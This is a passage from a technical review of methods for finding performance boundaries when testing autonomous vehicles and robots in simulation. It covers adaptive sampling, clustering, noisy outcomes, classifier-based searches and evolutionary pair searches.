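Many pairs show no change of decision. For the live tests, Mullins analysed about 123,000 runs of a revised mission and found that most pairs across the boundary between safe and unsafe runs differed only by small variations in the vehicle's path. Mullins and colleagues show one such pair, with two nearly identical tracks, one of which clips a no-go area. They contrast it with a pair found from continuous measurements, in which the vehicle decides to return at different points. Both pairs mark real changes in the score, but only the second is much use for debugging the vehicle's decision-making.

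### Finding where a new version does worse

Developers can also cluster the differences between two versions of the software. Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, gives an example in which a software change removes one failure region but creates another. If developers checked only the scenarios that used to fail, they would see an improvement and miss the new failure region.

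Ordinary regression testing, rerunning old tests after a change, assumes the change affects only nearby parts of the program. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing for robots that use the Robot Operating System, points out that this assumption fails for autonomous systems and that systematic research on the problem is scarce.

Stankiewicz and Kobilarov (2021), in *Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, offer a method that doesn't need both versions to run the same scenarios. This matters because an adaptive search will choose different scenarios for each version. They fit one surrogate model to the runs of old version A and another to the runs of new version B, then estimate the change in score at every run:

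- at a run of A, the change is B's predicted score minus A's actual score;
- at a run of B, the change is B's actual score minus A's predicted score.

Suppose version A scored 0.9 in a scenario, and the model of version B predicts 0.4, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.6. The estimated change is −0.5, with a range of −0.7 to −0.3. The whole range is below zero, so version B is probably worse there. The method then groups the runs with negative changes by the size of the drop and uses DBSCAN to divide each group into regions of the testing space.

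Stankiewicz and Kobilarov also partly address the problem of choosing DBSCAN's settings. They try several and keep the result with the highest *silhouette score*, which is high when runs are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the score favours compact clusters. When a boundary moves slightly between versions, the region of worse performance is a long, thin strip, and the highest-scoring result may split it into several clusters.

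They tested the prediction step on pairs of random functions made of flat plateaus. A *quantile random forest*, which combines many decision trees and gives a range as well as a prediction, was more accurate than a Gaussian process for every number of parameters and runs they tried. A neural network did slightly better when there were many runs. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the true changes fell outside the forest's 95 per cent ranges, so the ranges were wider than necessary. A developer who acts only when the whole range is below zero should get few false alarms but will miss some real declines.

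These tests didn't measure whether the clusters were right, which Stankiewicz and Kobilarov considered a more subjective question. They then applied the method to collision-avoidance software for a surface vessel. Stankiewicz proposes running the comparison automatically after every software change, alongside the usual checks for crashes and memory leaks.

### Mapping how a fallen robot can get up

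Mullins also adapted the search and clustering for ground robots that tip over and have to right themselves. Here each point in the testing space is a posture, given by the robot's joint angles and body orientation. The score is whether the posture is stable, which depends on the robot's centre of mass being above the face it rests on.

A stable region is a set of postures the robot can move between without tipping. At the edge of a region, the robot tips and lands in another stable region. Tipping is useful here because a robot on its back may have to tip several times to get upright. The map is a graph with stable regions as nodes and tips as links, and a plan for getting up is a path through the graph.

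Mean-shift doesn't suit this problem, since all stable postures have the same score. Mullins instead linked neighbouring postures in a *Gabriel graph*, which joins two points if no third point lies inside the sphere whose diameter is the line between them. He also set a maximum length for the links. He then removed the unstable postures and counted each group that was still connected as one stable region.

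On three simple robots with one, two and three joints, this approach reproduced the graphs that earlier researchers had obtained from a full grid of postures and checked on hardware. It needed about a tenth as many simulations, and for the two-joint robot the total time fell from 550 seconds to 75.

Mullins then analysed a US Navy bomb-disposal robot with five joints in its arm. The robot could right itself from 78 per cent of postures using only the joint that raises and lowers its shoulder, and from all of them when it could also swing the shoulder sideways. He didn't run the full grid for comparison, because it would have taken over a month with four joints and steps of 5 degrees.

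The clusters have a clearer meaning here than on the underwater mission, because two postures belong in the same cluster only if the robot can move from one to the other. This also makes clustering errors more serious. The method links postures that are close together without simulating the movement between them, so it could miss a thin unstable strip between two sampled postures and make an impossible plan look possible. The study also assumed flat ground, slow movements and motors strong enough for any posture. Mullins notes that limits on motor strength could break the connections within a region.

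### Can outcomes show whether a decision was good?

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that observed performance isn't enough to evaluate how an autonomous system makes decisions, especially if it will work in a team with people. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon.

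*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) explains that when a vehicle does something wrong, the fault may lie in how it perceived its surroundings, reasoned about them or selected an action. The cause could be a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data. Each needs a different repair, but the vehicle's path may look the same in every case. The paper therefore calls for *cognitive instrumentation*, meaning measurements of the software's internal states, much as engineers measure temperature and pressure inside an engine. Testers would need these measurements even if the software reported its own reasons, because they would have to check that the reports were true.

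The objection also applies to successes. Suppose a vehicle badly underestimates its remaining distance but gets home because the current happens to help. RAPT would label the run a total success, and the bad estimate would show up only if it caused a failure in a nearby scenario.

Boundary pairs answer part of the objection. Haugh and colleagues are concerned about performance in a limited number of tests, whereas RAPT can compare hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. Haugh and colleagues list four reasons to explain a system's behaviour: to diagnose faults, to predict what it will do, to find the limits of dependable performance, and to help people trust it appropriately. A boundary map can help predict behaviour and find those limits without access to the software, as long as the simulator is accurate.

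The objection is strongest for diagnosis. A pair can show that a shorter transmission window changes what the vehicle does, but not whether the software calculated the fuel correctly or whether leaving early was sensible given the information it had. Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that black-box testing is limited to what testers can observe from outside, and that it can be hard to tell when a new behaviour has begun. In APL's own examples, APL had written the autonomy software and knew its rules for turning back. Someone testing a contractor's software without access to the code would have the same tracks but would have to guess the rules.

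The two approaches work well together. Recording every internal state for a million runs would produce more data than anyone could read, and Haugh and colleagues warn that a complete record of a system's state is usually too complex to serve as an explanation. A boundary pair narrows the search to two similar runs and the moment when their paths separate. If the developer can provide the fuel estimate and chosen action at that moment, an engineer can check directly whether the software made a mistake.

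## What happens when the same scenario can both succeed and fail?

Comparing the two scenarios in a boundary pair is useful only if each would end the same way again. RAPT's first studies ensured this by using software and a simulator with no randomness. But at sea, currents shift and sensors make errors, and some autonomy software makes random choices. Mullins and colleagues show one underwater scenario that ended in total success on its first run, only safety success on its second, and only mission success on its third.

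The vehicle's path hardly changed between the three runs. The vehicle can detect obstacles with sonar, but it can't sense no-go areas, so it avoids them using an inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the vehicle's own motion. The estimate drifts, and a small error can make the vehicle clip a no-go area or miss a survey area. The software doesn't account for this error when planning a path.

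Simulators can add randomness of their own. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, list causes such as physics calculations, the timing of parallel processes and delays in messages between programs. They cite a study of driving software by Amini and colleagues, in which 4 to 68 per cent of tests gave unstable results by one measure, depending on the set-up, and up to 74 per cent by another. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes simulated currents repeatable, but it doesn't control timing. Testers need to know which kind of randomness affected a result, because a failure that depends on how busy the computer was isn't evidence that the system would fail at sea.

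### From a line to a band

In an example from Mullins, an underwater vehicle must place a sensor within 50 metres of a target. The chance of failure rises from about 0 to about 1 as the current increases from 3 to 7 metres per second. A simple model gives much the same result if the average error is 10 metres for every metre per second of current and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 metres.

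| Current | Average error | Chance of failure | Variance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 30 m | 2% | 0.02 |
| 4 m/s | 40 m | 16% | 0.13 |
| 5 m/s | 50 m | 50% | 0.25 |
| 6 m/s | 60 m | 84% | 0.13 |
| 7 m/s | 70 m | 98% | 0.02 |

Randomness widens the boundary from a single point at 5 m/s to a band about 4 m/s wide. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*). This equals 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)², so it peaks at *p* = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides.

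NNDV, RAPT's nearest-neighbour search, looks for places where neighbouring runs have different outcomes, so it tends to sample the middle of a band where the same scenario can both succeed and fail. However, it can't distinguish differences caused by the scenarios from differences caused by chance.

### Searching a blurred boundary

APL generated 40,000 scenarios that varied the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area, and ran each one ten times to see what realistic noise looks like. The vehicle's closest distance to the no-go area varied around a smooth curve, much like the error in the sensor example.

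The researchers then built artificial functions with the same kind of noise, so that they knew where the true boundaries were. One was the earlier two-parameter function with flat plates, changed so that a run could return the wrong label with probability

0.5 · exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

where *d* is the distance to the nearest edge and σ is the width of the band. (Mullins prints σ instead of σ², but he describes it as a standard deviation.) A run exactly on an edge is a coin toss. At a distance of σ the chance of a wrong label is 30 per cent, and at 2σ it is 7 per cent.

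NNDV found the boundaries better than a Sobol sequence when the band was narrow, but its advantage shrank as σ grew. By σ = 0.35, it was spreading its runs as evenly as the Sobol sequence. At that σ, if each axis has length 1, a run 0.2 from the nearest edge has a 42 per cent chance of a wrong label, so the outcomes contain almost no pattern for a search to follow. Mullins and colleagues reasonably regard an even spread as the right fallback.

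The size of NNDV's advantage on narrower bands is harder to interpret. The 2019 article counts a run as near a boundary if it is within 0.01 of it, but Mullins gives 0.1 for the same test. The 0.1 figure is more likely, because the article's precision chart starts at 10 per cent, and a Sobol sequence had scored only 6.4 per cent at 0.01 on the version without noise. On a two-kilometre axis, 0.1 is 200 metres, which is a lenient standard.

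Mullins also tested a harder kind of noise, in which any run can return the wrong label, however far it is from an edge. NNDV's performance fell steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent, though it still beat the Sobol sequence. NNDV's formula explains the fall, because if one of a candidate's four neighbours has a wrong label, half of the pairs disagree, as they might at a real edge. In a uniform region, about 19 per cent of candidates would have at least one such neighbour at a 5 per cent error rate, and about 34 per cent would at a 10 per cent rate. The search wastes runs near these wrong labels until the shrinking distances lower the candidates' ratings.

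### Separating decisions from drift

APL then returned to the underwater simulator and raised the navigation drift from zero to 0.3 and then 1 metre per second. These settings are harsh, since even a steady drift of 0.3 m/s would put the position estimate off by more than a kilometre after an hour.

Without drift, the boundaries were clean lines. As drift increased, the vehicle began to miss its waypoints, then hit obstacles and no-go areas more often. The boundaries widened until RAPT classified the whole testing space as boundary, which described the scores accurately but didn't help in choosing tests.

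The remedy was to cluster the runs by continuous scores, such as distances, using the sub-clustering method. Suppose a vehicle must come within 20 metres of a waypoint. When it tries to reach the waypoint, drift leaves it between 5 and 60 metres away, and when it turns back early, it gets no closer than 800 metres. A yes-or-no score counts both near misses and early returns as failures. Mean-shift clustering with a width of 100 metres puts all the attempts in one group and the early returns in another, so the boundary between the groups marks where the vehicle's decision changes.

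Scenario 35775 shows why this is useful. It starts when the tidal current is near its peak, and small errors in the position estimate affect whether the software calculates that it has enough fuel to continue. The vehicle returned safely in half the runs and hit an obstacle on the way back in the other half. Engineers would want to find this scenario, but mission success varied less there than in some scenarios where the vehicle always made the same decision.

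In a hypothetical case, a vehicle always tries to reach a small survey area and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so the variance of its pass/fail result is 0.24. If it instead turns back in half the runs, its success rate drops to 20 per cent and that variance to 0.16. But the variance of its distance from the area rises, because some runs now end hundreds of metres away. Mullins found such a spike at scenario 35775 and suggested using continuous scores to guide the search as well as the later analysis.

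To measure how sharp the boundaries were, APL trained a classification tree to predict which side of a boundary a run would fall on. The *classification loss* is the share of wrong predictions the tree makes on runs it wasn't trained on. As drift increased, the loss for the success-or-failure boundaries grew until the tree did no better than chance, while the loss for boundaries based on the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point stayed about the same.

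This is good evidence that drift hardly changed where the vehicle made its main decisions on this mission, but weaker evidence for the method in general. APL tested two distances on one vehicle, whose software uses a simple fuel rule to decide when to turn back, and other continuous scores may be more sensitive to drift. A low loss can also occur when one group is much larger than the other, because a tree that always predicts the larger group will usually be right. That explanation is less likely here because the maps show the same boundaries at every level of drift.

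Mullins and colleagues conclude that the vehicle's navigation is unreliable but its decision-making is stable. Engineers can use that distinction to identify which part to repair, but it doesn't make the mission more likely to succeed. At the highest drift, the vehicle consistently missed its target even though its decision boundaries didn't move.

The stability may even be part of the problem. Software that accounted for its position error would stay farther from no-go areas as drift increased, so its boundaries should move. A tester therefore needs two maps, one of what the vehicle decides to do and one of how often it succeeds.

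### How much can repeats show?

The second map requires success rates. With *n* repeats of a scenario, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate. The table shows what a tester would see if *p* were 50 per cent.

| Repeats | Standard error | Range containing the observed rate at least 95% of the time | Chance that all runs end the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
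| 3 | 29 percentage points | 0–100% | 25% |
| 10 | 16 points | 20–80% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 5 points | 40–60% | Almost zero |

If a scenario succeeds half the time, there is a one in four chance that three runs will all have the same outcome. Ten runs will almost certainly show both outcomes, but they can't reliably distinguish a 50 per cent success rate from 70 per cent. A hundred runs can, but running each of APL's 40,000 scenarios that many times would take 1,000 machines more than five months if each run lasted an hour. Repeated runs also can't correct an error that the simulator makes every time.

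Testers can save runs by stopping once the answer is clear. If a scenario needs a 90 per cent success rate and three of its first five runs fail, there is little point in doing another 95, because a scenario that met the standard would have less than a 1 per cent chance of failing that often. Checking after every run raises the chance of a wrong decision, so the stopping rule has to account for that. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026) develops rules of this kind for yes-or-no results and reuses the same runs to check several possible thresholds.

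Shorter tests can help too. Valle and colleagues cut failing tests of an elevator system and a mobile robot down to the parts needed to cause the failure. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because fewer random events came before it. An engineer could similarly start an underwater run shortly before the decision that went wrong. This would help find the cause, but it wouldn't show how often the full mission fails.

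### Repeating a scenario or trying a new one

Repeating a scenario uses up runs that could explore new ones. If 50 neighbouring scenarios have nearly the same success rate, running each ten times estimates their average rate to within about 4 percentage points. Running 500 different scenarios from the same area once each would estimate it equally well and cover the area more thoroughly.

Repeated runs are better for explaining a particular boundary pair. If one scenario succeeds and its neighbour fails, there may be a sharp boundary between them, or both may lie in a band where either outcome is possible. Running each scenario ten more times will usually show which is true.

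Repeated runs also reduce the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process. If the noise level is known, replacing the repeated runs of each scenario with their average doesn't change the model's predictions. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to make the fitting time depend on the number of different scenarios rather than the total number of runs. For 40,000 scenarios run ten times each, the main calculation becomes about 1,000 times faster.

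Binois and colleagues choose each new run to minimise the model's average variance over the whole testing space. They derive a noise threshold for each untried location, and repeating an old run is the better choice if the noise meets or exceeds the threshold at all of them. In one example with five finished runs, two noise patterns that were identical at those five points led to opposite choices. Their aim was to make the model accurate everywhere, not to find a boundary.

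In *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Lyu and Ludkovski (2020) studied the same choice for level sets. Their searches use few repeats while exploring and more as they approach the boundary. The table shows results for a function with six inputs. The error is the weighted share of test points that the model put on the wrong side of the threshold.

| Total runs | Repeats per scenario | Different scenarios | Error | Time |
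|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10 | 600 | 3.0% | 1,935 s |
| 6,000 | Adaptive (multi-level) | 241 | 3.7% | 294 s |
| 30,000 | 50 | 600 | 1.5% | 1,654 s |
| 30,000 | 100 | 330 | 1.6% | 462 s |
| 30,000 | Adaptive (stepwise) | 374 | 1.6% | 996 s |

Adaptive repeats reduced the time spent choosing runs and fitting the model, but didn't make better use of the runs themselves. The 27 minutes saved would be negligible if each of the 6,000 runs took an hour. The main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to guess a suitable number of repeats, which rose from about 10 for 6,000 runs to about 100 for 50,000.

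RAPT has even less reason to repeat runs during a search, because NNDV can handle a million different scenarios. It would make more sense to search with single runs and then repeat the boundary pairs that engineers want to study or test live.

### Searching for a chosen success rate

When the same scenario can both succeed and fail, testers have to decide what success rate is good enough. RAPT's search avoided the threshold used in level-set estimation, but here testers need one again. For example, the boundary might be the set of scenarios where the success rate is exactly 90 per cent. But randomness also helps, because it often makes the probability of success change gradually where the outcome would otherwise change abruptly, and this suits a smooth surrogate model better.

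Single yes-or-no results are still very noisy. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) worked on experiments in which people try to spot a faint visual pattern. The success rate runs from 50 per cent, for guessing, to 100 per cent, and the aim is to find where it reaches 75 per cent. At that rate, the standard deviation of one answer is 0.43, almost as large as the 0.5 range of possible success rates.

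The straddle rule was among the best on the test function with two parameters, but it did worse than a Sobol sequence on the one with eight. Uncertainty is greatest at the edges of the testing space, and with so much noise a few runs there barely reduce it, so the search keeps choosing more runs there. On a function with six parameters, another rule that scored each candidate run in isolation put 99 per cent of its runs near an edge, compared with 47 per cent for the Sobol sequence. The best rules instead estimated how each run would change the map of the whole space.

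Very large random errors cause a different problem, because a standard Gaussian process assumes they are rare. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2018) tests models based on Student's *t* distribution, which allows for more extreme values. In a later two-parameter test by Lyu and Ludkovski, with ten repeats per scenario, switching to such a model cut the error from 3.4 to 2.4 per cent.

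*An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell, 2025) divides the testing space into cells and keeps splitting those where the estimated score is close to the threshold relative to its likely error. Smaller cells need more precise scores, and therefore more repeats. If the approximation error falls with the square of the cell size, halving the cell size requires 16 times as many repeats at each point. For an error of 1 per cent, the theory then implies roughly 30 times less computing than refining every cell, ignoring constant factors. The paper's test functions had two or three dimensions. With 18 parameters, splitting one cell in half along every axis would create 262,144 new cells.

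Some surrogate models learn how much scores vary within each scenario without repeated runs. *Reliability analysis for non-deterministic limit-states using stochastic emulators* (2024) uses two such models to estimate failure probabilities, and *AL-SPCE* (2025) adds adaptive selection of the simulation runs. The second paper notes that few methods exist for simulators whose results vary.

Another approach treats the random factors as extra inputs. Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez (2025) use it in *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* to find settings where the probability of failure stays below a limit, such as 5 per cent. For an underwater mission, the search would choose both an obstacle position and a current, and the model would use the result to predict the same current's effect at nearby positions. The search needs to trace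 the boundary across positions and currents only well enough to tell which positions meet the limit. On three test functions, the method chose its first run in less than half the time of an earlier method with the same aim. The tester has to know how likely each current is and be able to set it in the simulator, so the method can't handle random changes in the timing of the simulator's own processes.

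## How do other boundary searches work, and when do they do better?

RAPT looks for places where neighbouring runs have different outcomes. Some other searches fit a classifier to the finished runs and sample along its decision boundary. Others evolve pairs of scenarios until one passes and the other fails, and still others choose new runs in parts of the testing space that no run has reached. Researchers have tried most of these methods on driving software.

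### Sampling along a classifier's edge

The simplest adaptive search uses a classifier to predict a label for each new scenario, such as "collision" or "no collision", then runs the scenario whose label is least certain.

Gaussian process classification expresses that uncertainty as a probability. It fits an ordinary Gaussian process to a hidden, unbounded score, then uses an S-shaped function to convert the score to a probability between 0 and 1. The boundary is where the predicted probability of a collision is 50 per cent. Batsch and colleagues used this method without adaptive sampling in their traffic-jam study, varying the car's speed, the traffic's speed and the width of the radar beam. Two maps fitted to different sets of about 100 runs were up to 4.5 units apart, while two maps fitted to about 1,000 runs were at most 1.25 apart. These distances mix kilometres per hour with degrees,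 so they show that the maps converge but not how accurate they are.

Batsch and colleagues considered nearest-neighbour classification unreliable close to a boundary. This is a fair objection to predicting outcomes from neighbours, but NNDV uses disagreement between neighbours only to decide where to sample next.

A support vector machine instead computes a decision function,

*f*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*

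where *y*ᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the label of run *i*, and *K* shrinks as the distance between two scenarios grows. The weight αᵢ is zero for most runs, so only those near the dividing surface affect it. The sign of *f* gives the predicted label, and a value near zero means that the scenario is close to the surface. Ryu and Wei (2022), in *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method*, combined a support vector machine with active learning to reduce the number of expensive driving simulations.

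*Margin sampling* runs the candidates with the smallest |*f*|. Like the entropy rule for Gaussian processes, it tends to keep sampling the same stretch of boundary. Betti and colleagues compared several ways to fix this, including their own.

| Method | How it chooses the next batch |
|---|---|
| Margin | Takes the candidates closest to the estimated boundary |
| Cluster | Groups the candidates near the boundary and runs the centre of each group |
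| Margin with diversity | Takes candidates near the boundary that are far from each other and from finished runs |
| MALA | Generates candidates by a random walk that drifts towards the boundary, then picks a well-spread subset |
| HMC (their own) | Generates candidates by moving along the boundary, then picks a well-spread subset |
| Random | Takes well-spread points without looking at any results |

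HMC stands for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method borrowed from physics. The search defines an energy

*U*(*x*) = (β/2) *f*(*x*)²

which is zero on the estimated boundary and rises on both sides, like a valley whose floor follows the boundary. It then gives an imaginary particle a push and calculates the path. The valley's sides steer the particle back towards the floor but barely slow its movement along it, so it travels a long way along the boundary. MALA uses the same valley, but its particle moves in small random steps and spreads out slowly.

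The search produces 2,000 candidates this way in each round and runs 5 or 10 of them. In a timing test with up to ten parameters, generating all the candidates for a search that grew from 30 runs to 200 took about a minute, which is negligible if each simulation takes a minute or more.

### Two ways to measure a map's accuracy

Betti and colleagues judged the maps by two measures, which can disagree sharply. The *F1 score* measures how well a map predicts outcomes:

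F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

If the tester is predicting failures, *a* is the number of failures the map predicts correctly, *b* is the number of false alarms and *c* is the number of failures it misses. A perfect map scores 1. The *Hausdorff distance* measures the worst error in the boundary's position. It is the greatest distance from any point on either boundary, true or estimated, to the nearest point on the other.

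Suppose a vehicle fails throughout the lower half of a square testing space with sides of length 1. It also fails in a channel 0.02 wide, running from the middle of the square up to a height of 0.9. Map A leaves out the channel. Map B shows it but has the main edge 0.01 too low. A tester checks both maps against 10,000 evenly spread scenarios.

| Map | Wrong predictions | F1 | Hausdorff distance |
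|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the channel | 80 | 0.992 | 0.40 |
| B, with the main edge slightly low | 98 | 0.990 | 0.01 |

Map A has the better F1 score even though it misses the channel, whose sides make up 44 per cent of the true boundary. On an axis two kilometres long, map A's worst error is 800 metres, compared with 20 metres for map B. Missing the channel barely lowers F1 because the channel contains few scenarios. F1 is a suitable measure for someone who wants to predict the outcome of a randomly chosen scenario, but it is a poor guide to whether a search has found the whole boundary.

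The Hausdorff distance depends on a single worst point, so one isolated region wrongly marked as failing can give an otherwise good map a bad score. It also requires knowing the true boundary. The coverage measure used to test RAPT does too, but it shows how much of the boundary a search has missed, not just the distance at the worst point.

### Results on wavy boundaries and simulators

Betti and colleagues first tested the searches on three artificial boundaries in a square with both axes running from −1 to 1. Every search started with 10 runs, and the results are averages over 200 different sets of starting runs.

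| Boundary | Final number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ = 0.3 + 0.4 sin(π*x*₁) | 100 | All the adaptive methods reached a high F1. HMC had a slight lead in Hausdorff distance. |
| *x*₂ = 0.3 + *x*₁ + 0.4 sin(2π*x*₁) | 150 | HMC did best on both measures. Margin and cluster sampling did worse than random on Hausdorff distance. |
| *x*₂ = 0.05 + *x*₁ + 0.3 sin(4π*x*₁) | 150 | Random sampling led early on. HMC later did best on Hausdorff distance. |

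Margin and cluster sampling missed whole stretches of the second boundary. Adding the well-spread selection to margin sampling fixed much of this problem, so that simple step accounts for a good part of HMC's advantage over plain margin sampling. Moving along the boundary brought a further gain, which was clearer in Hausdorff distance than in F1.

The third boundary shows when an adaptive search can do worse than random sampling. Ten evenly spread runs form about three columns across the square, but the boundary's formula has four full waves. The first classifier can't reproduce waves that the runs missed, so the adaptive methods start by refining a boundary with the wrong shape. Random sampling keeps filling the gaps and reveals the waves sooner. The paper reports that random sampling led early on both measures, but it also reports that cluster sampling had the highest early F1, so only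 random sampling's lead in Hausdorff distance is clear.

Betti and colleagues suggest a larger starting set when the tester expects a complicated boundary, but testers of new autonomy software rarely know in advance how complicated the boundary will be. Reserving part of every batch for evenly spread runs would be safer, though it would slow progress on simple boundaries.

The paper then turns to simulators whose outputs jump or change very steeply, and includes the straddle rule for Gaussian processes.

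| Simulator | Parameters | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling over two dips, which stops in one of them | 3 | 250 | Straddle did well at first but never reached an F1 of 0.97 |
| Genetic switch with two stable states | 4 | 250 | The Gaussian-process searches never reached 0.95, and only HMC reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of trials |
| Flood after a dam breaks | 4 | 200 | The Gaussian-process searches stayed inaccurate, and HMC needed the fewest runs |

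This is good evidence that a classifier beats a Gaussian process at locating a cliff precisely. The comparison was fair because all the methods had the same budgets and the Gaussian processes used the less smooth Matérn kernel. The ball example suggests that a Gaussian process may still be better with only a few dozen runs. However, the simulator results use only F1, so any of these searches could have missed a narrow stretch of boundary without lowering its score much.

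The method has two limits for mapping an autonomous vehicle. It refines the piece of boundary that the first runs found, and Betti and colleagues see no clear reason why it would discover a separate piece. Training time for the support vector machine also grows between quadratically and cubically with the number of runs. This is manageable for 250 runs but would make a million-run search like APL's impractical.

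### Evolving pairs that straddle the boundary

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, changes them at random, and selects the best. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, an evolutionary search for testing software that contains neural networks. Each candidate in DeepJanus is a pair of similar scenarios that the search tries to turn into a boundary pair.

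In the driving test, each scenario is a road. A simulated car has to stay in its lane, and the score *e* is its smallest margin from the lane's edge, which is negative if the car leaves the lane. For a pair of roads, the search minimises the product *e*₁*e*₂, replacing any negative product with −1. For example, margins of 0.5 and 0.2 metres give a product of 0.10. If a change to the second road sends the car 0.1 metres over the edge, the product becomes negative and is replaced with −1, the best possible value. The product is also positive when the car leaves the lane on both roads, so the search can approach the boundary from either side.

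A second formula rewards variety:

quality = distance to the nearest saved pair − *k* × distance between the pair's two roads

This formula rewards pairs for being in unexplored parts of the boundary and, more weakly, for having two roads that are close to each other. In the driving test, *k* was only 0.01. When two pairs are very close to each other, DeepJanus saves only the tighter one, so the final collection doesn't fill up with near-copies.

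Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a lane-keeping network, one trained on varied roads and the other on a single wavy road. They checked the failing roads against American design guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed.

| Version | Failing roads on the boundary | Roads that met the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| Trained on one road | 229 | 56 |

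The first version therefore failed almost only on bends that engineers shouldn't build. Checking whether scenarios are realistic makes a boundary map more useful, because a boundary made up of unrealistic scenarios matters much less than one that crosses ordinary conditions. The check requires a clear standard for what is realistic. Highway engineers have one for bends, but there may not be one for how obstacles are arranged on the seabed.

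*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GenBo, which varies the car's starting position, heading and speed without changing the track. GenBo begins with a pair of similar starts from which the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds. It then makes both starts harder in several steps, for example by increasing the speed or moving the car away from the lane's centre. If the car fails from both starts in the last pair, GenBo tries a pair halfway back along the sequence, and keeps halving until it finds a pair with opposite outcomes.

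Halving locates one point on a boundary efficiently. If a success and a failure are 0.3 apart, five runs on the line between them narrow the gap to less than 0.01, whether there are two parameters or 18. A tester could use this to bring together the widely separated pairs that RAPT finds in large testing spaces. The line might cross a third performance mode, so the tester would have to check which boundary the final pair straddles. A single chance result can also send the search into the wrong half.

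Biagiola and Tonella deal with chance by repeating runs. When GenBo finds a pair, it reruns both starts three times and saves the pair if the outcomes differ at least twice. After the search it repeats each saved pair ten more times, and the analysis includes any pair whose outcomes differ at least once. These checks remove many flukes, but they can't distinguish a sharp edge from a band where either outcome is possible. Suppose the car succeeds half the time from each start. If a difference counts whichever start fails, the pair passes the first check half the time and the second almost always. Reporting the success rate of each start would be more informative.

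GenBo found an average of 6.1 pairs per search, against 1.8 for a simple evolutionary search that used the same kinds of change. Both methods tested four versions of a neural network called Dave-2 and an autopilot that knew the track. Each search could run up to 400 simulations before the repeats, so GenBo used roughly 65 simulations for each pair. Mapping a whole boundary in four dimensions at that rate would take a lot of simulations, but Biagiola and Tonella also used the pairs to improve the drivers. They let the autopilot drive from the failing starts, added its steering to the training data and retrained the two best networks. The networks' average success rates on new tracks rose from 9 to 33 per cent and from 19 to 33 per cent, although both still failed every time on several tracks.

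*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) accounts for chance within the search itself, using a probabilistic fitness function to find the edge of the conditions under which a machine-learning component is likely to make the whole vehicle unsafe. On a simulated car, the method was better at finding varied parts of the boundary than random search or a standard genetic algorithm.

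### Filling the unexplored space

Searches that evolve pairs or follow a classifier's edge can miss boundaries far from those they have already found. Coverage-driven searches address this by also targeting unexplored space.

In *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat every finished run as the centre of a sphere and assume that all scenarios inside the sphere have the same outcome. Before running a new batch, the search moves its scenarios as though the existing spheres repelled them, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Failed runs have smaller spheres and repel less, so later runs can come closer to them. The search stops once the spheres cover nearly the whole testing space.

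Ge and colleagues tested this search on a car-following task in which another car cuts in, using batches of 200 runs. For the same number of runs, it found more failures than random sampling or an evenly spread design. Making all the spheres the same size covered the space sooner but found fewer failures. These results concern failures, so they don't show how accurately the search would locate a boundary. The assumption behind the spheres is also wrong at the boundary, the region a boundary search needs to map, because any sphere that a boundary crosses contains both outcomes.

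The method has the great advantage of not needing an initial clue about where failures occur. If spheres of radius 0.06 centred on the runs cover the whole space, any failure region large enough to contain such a sphere will have a run inside it. But on axes of length 1, covering the space takes at least 1,100 runs with three parameters and over four million with six. With 18 parameters, a search would never reach the stopping rule.

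### Choosing between them

The searches differ as much in what they require from the tester as in how they choose runs.

| Search | What the tester supplies | Parameters in published tests | Parallel runs | Random outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC with a classifier | Pass or fail, and numerical parameters | 2 to 6 | Batches of 5 or 10 | Left to future work |
| DeepJanus | A margin from failure, and rules for changing a scenario | 18 coordinates per road | All the new pairs in a generation | No repeats |
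| GenBo | Pass or fail, limits on valid starts, and rules for changing them | 4 | Halving is sequential, but separate searches could run at once | Repeats each pair it finds |
| Sphere packing | Pass or fail, and the sizes of the spheres | 3 in its main demonstration | Batches of 200 | No repeats |
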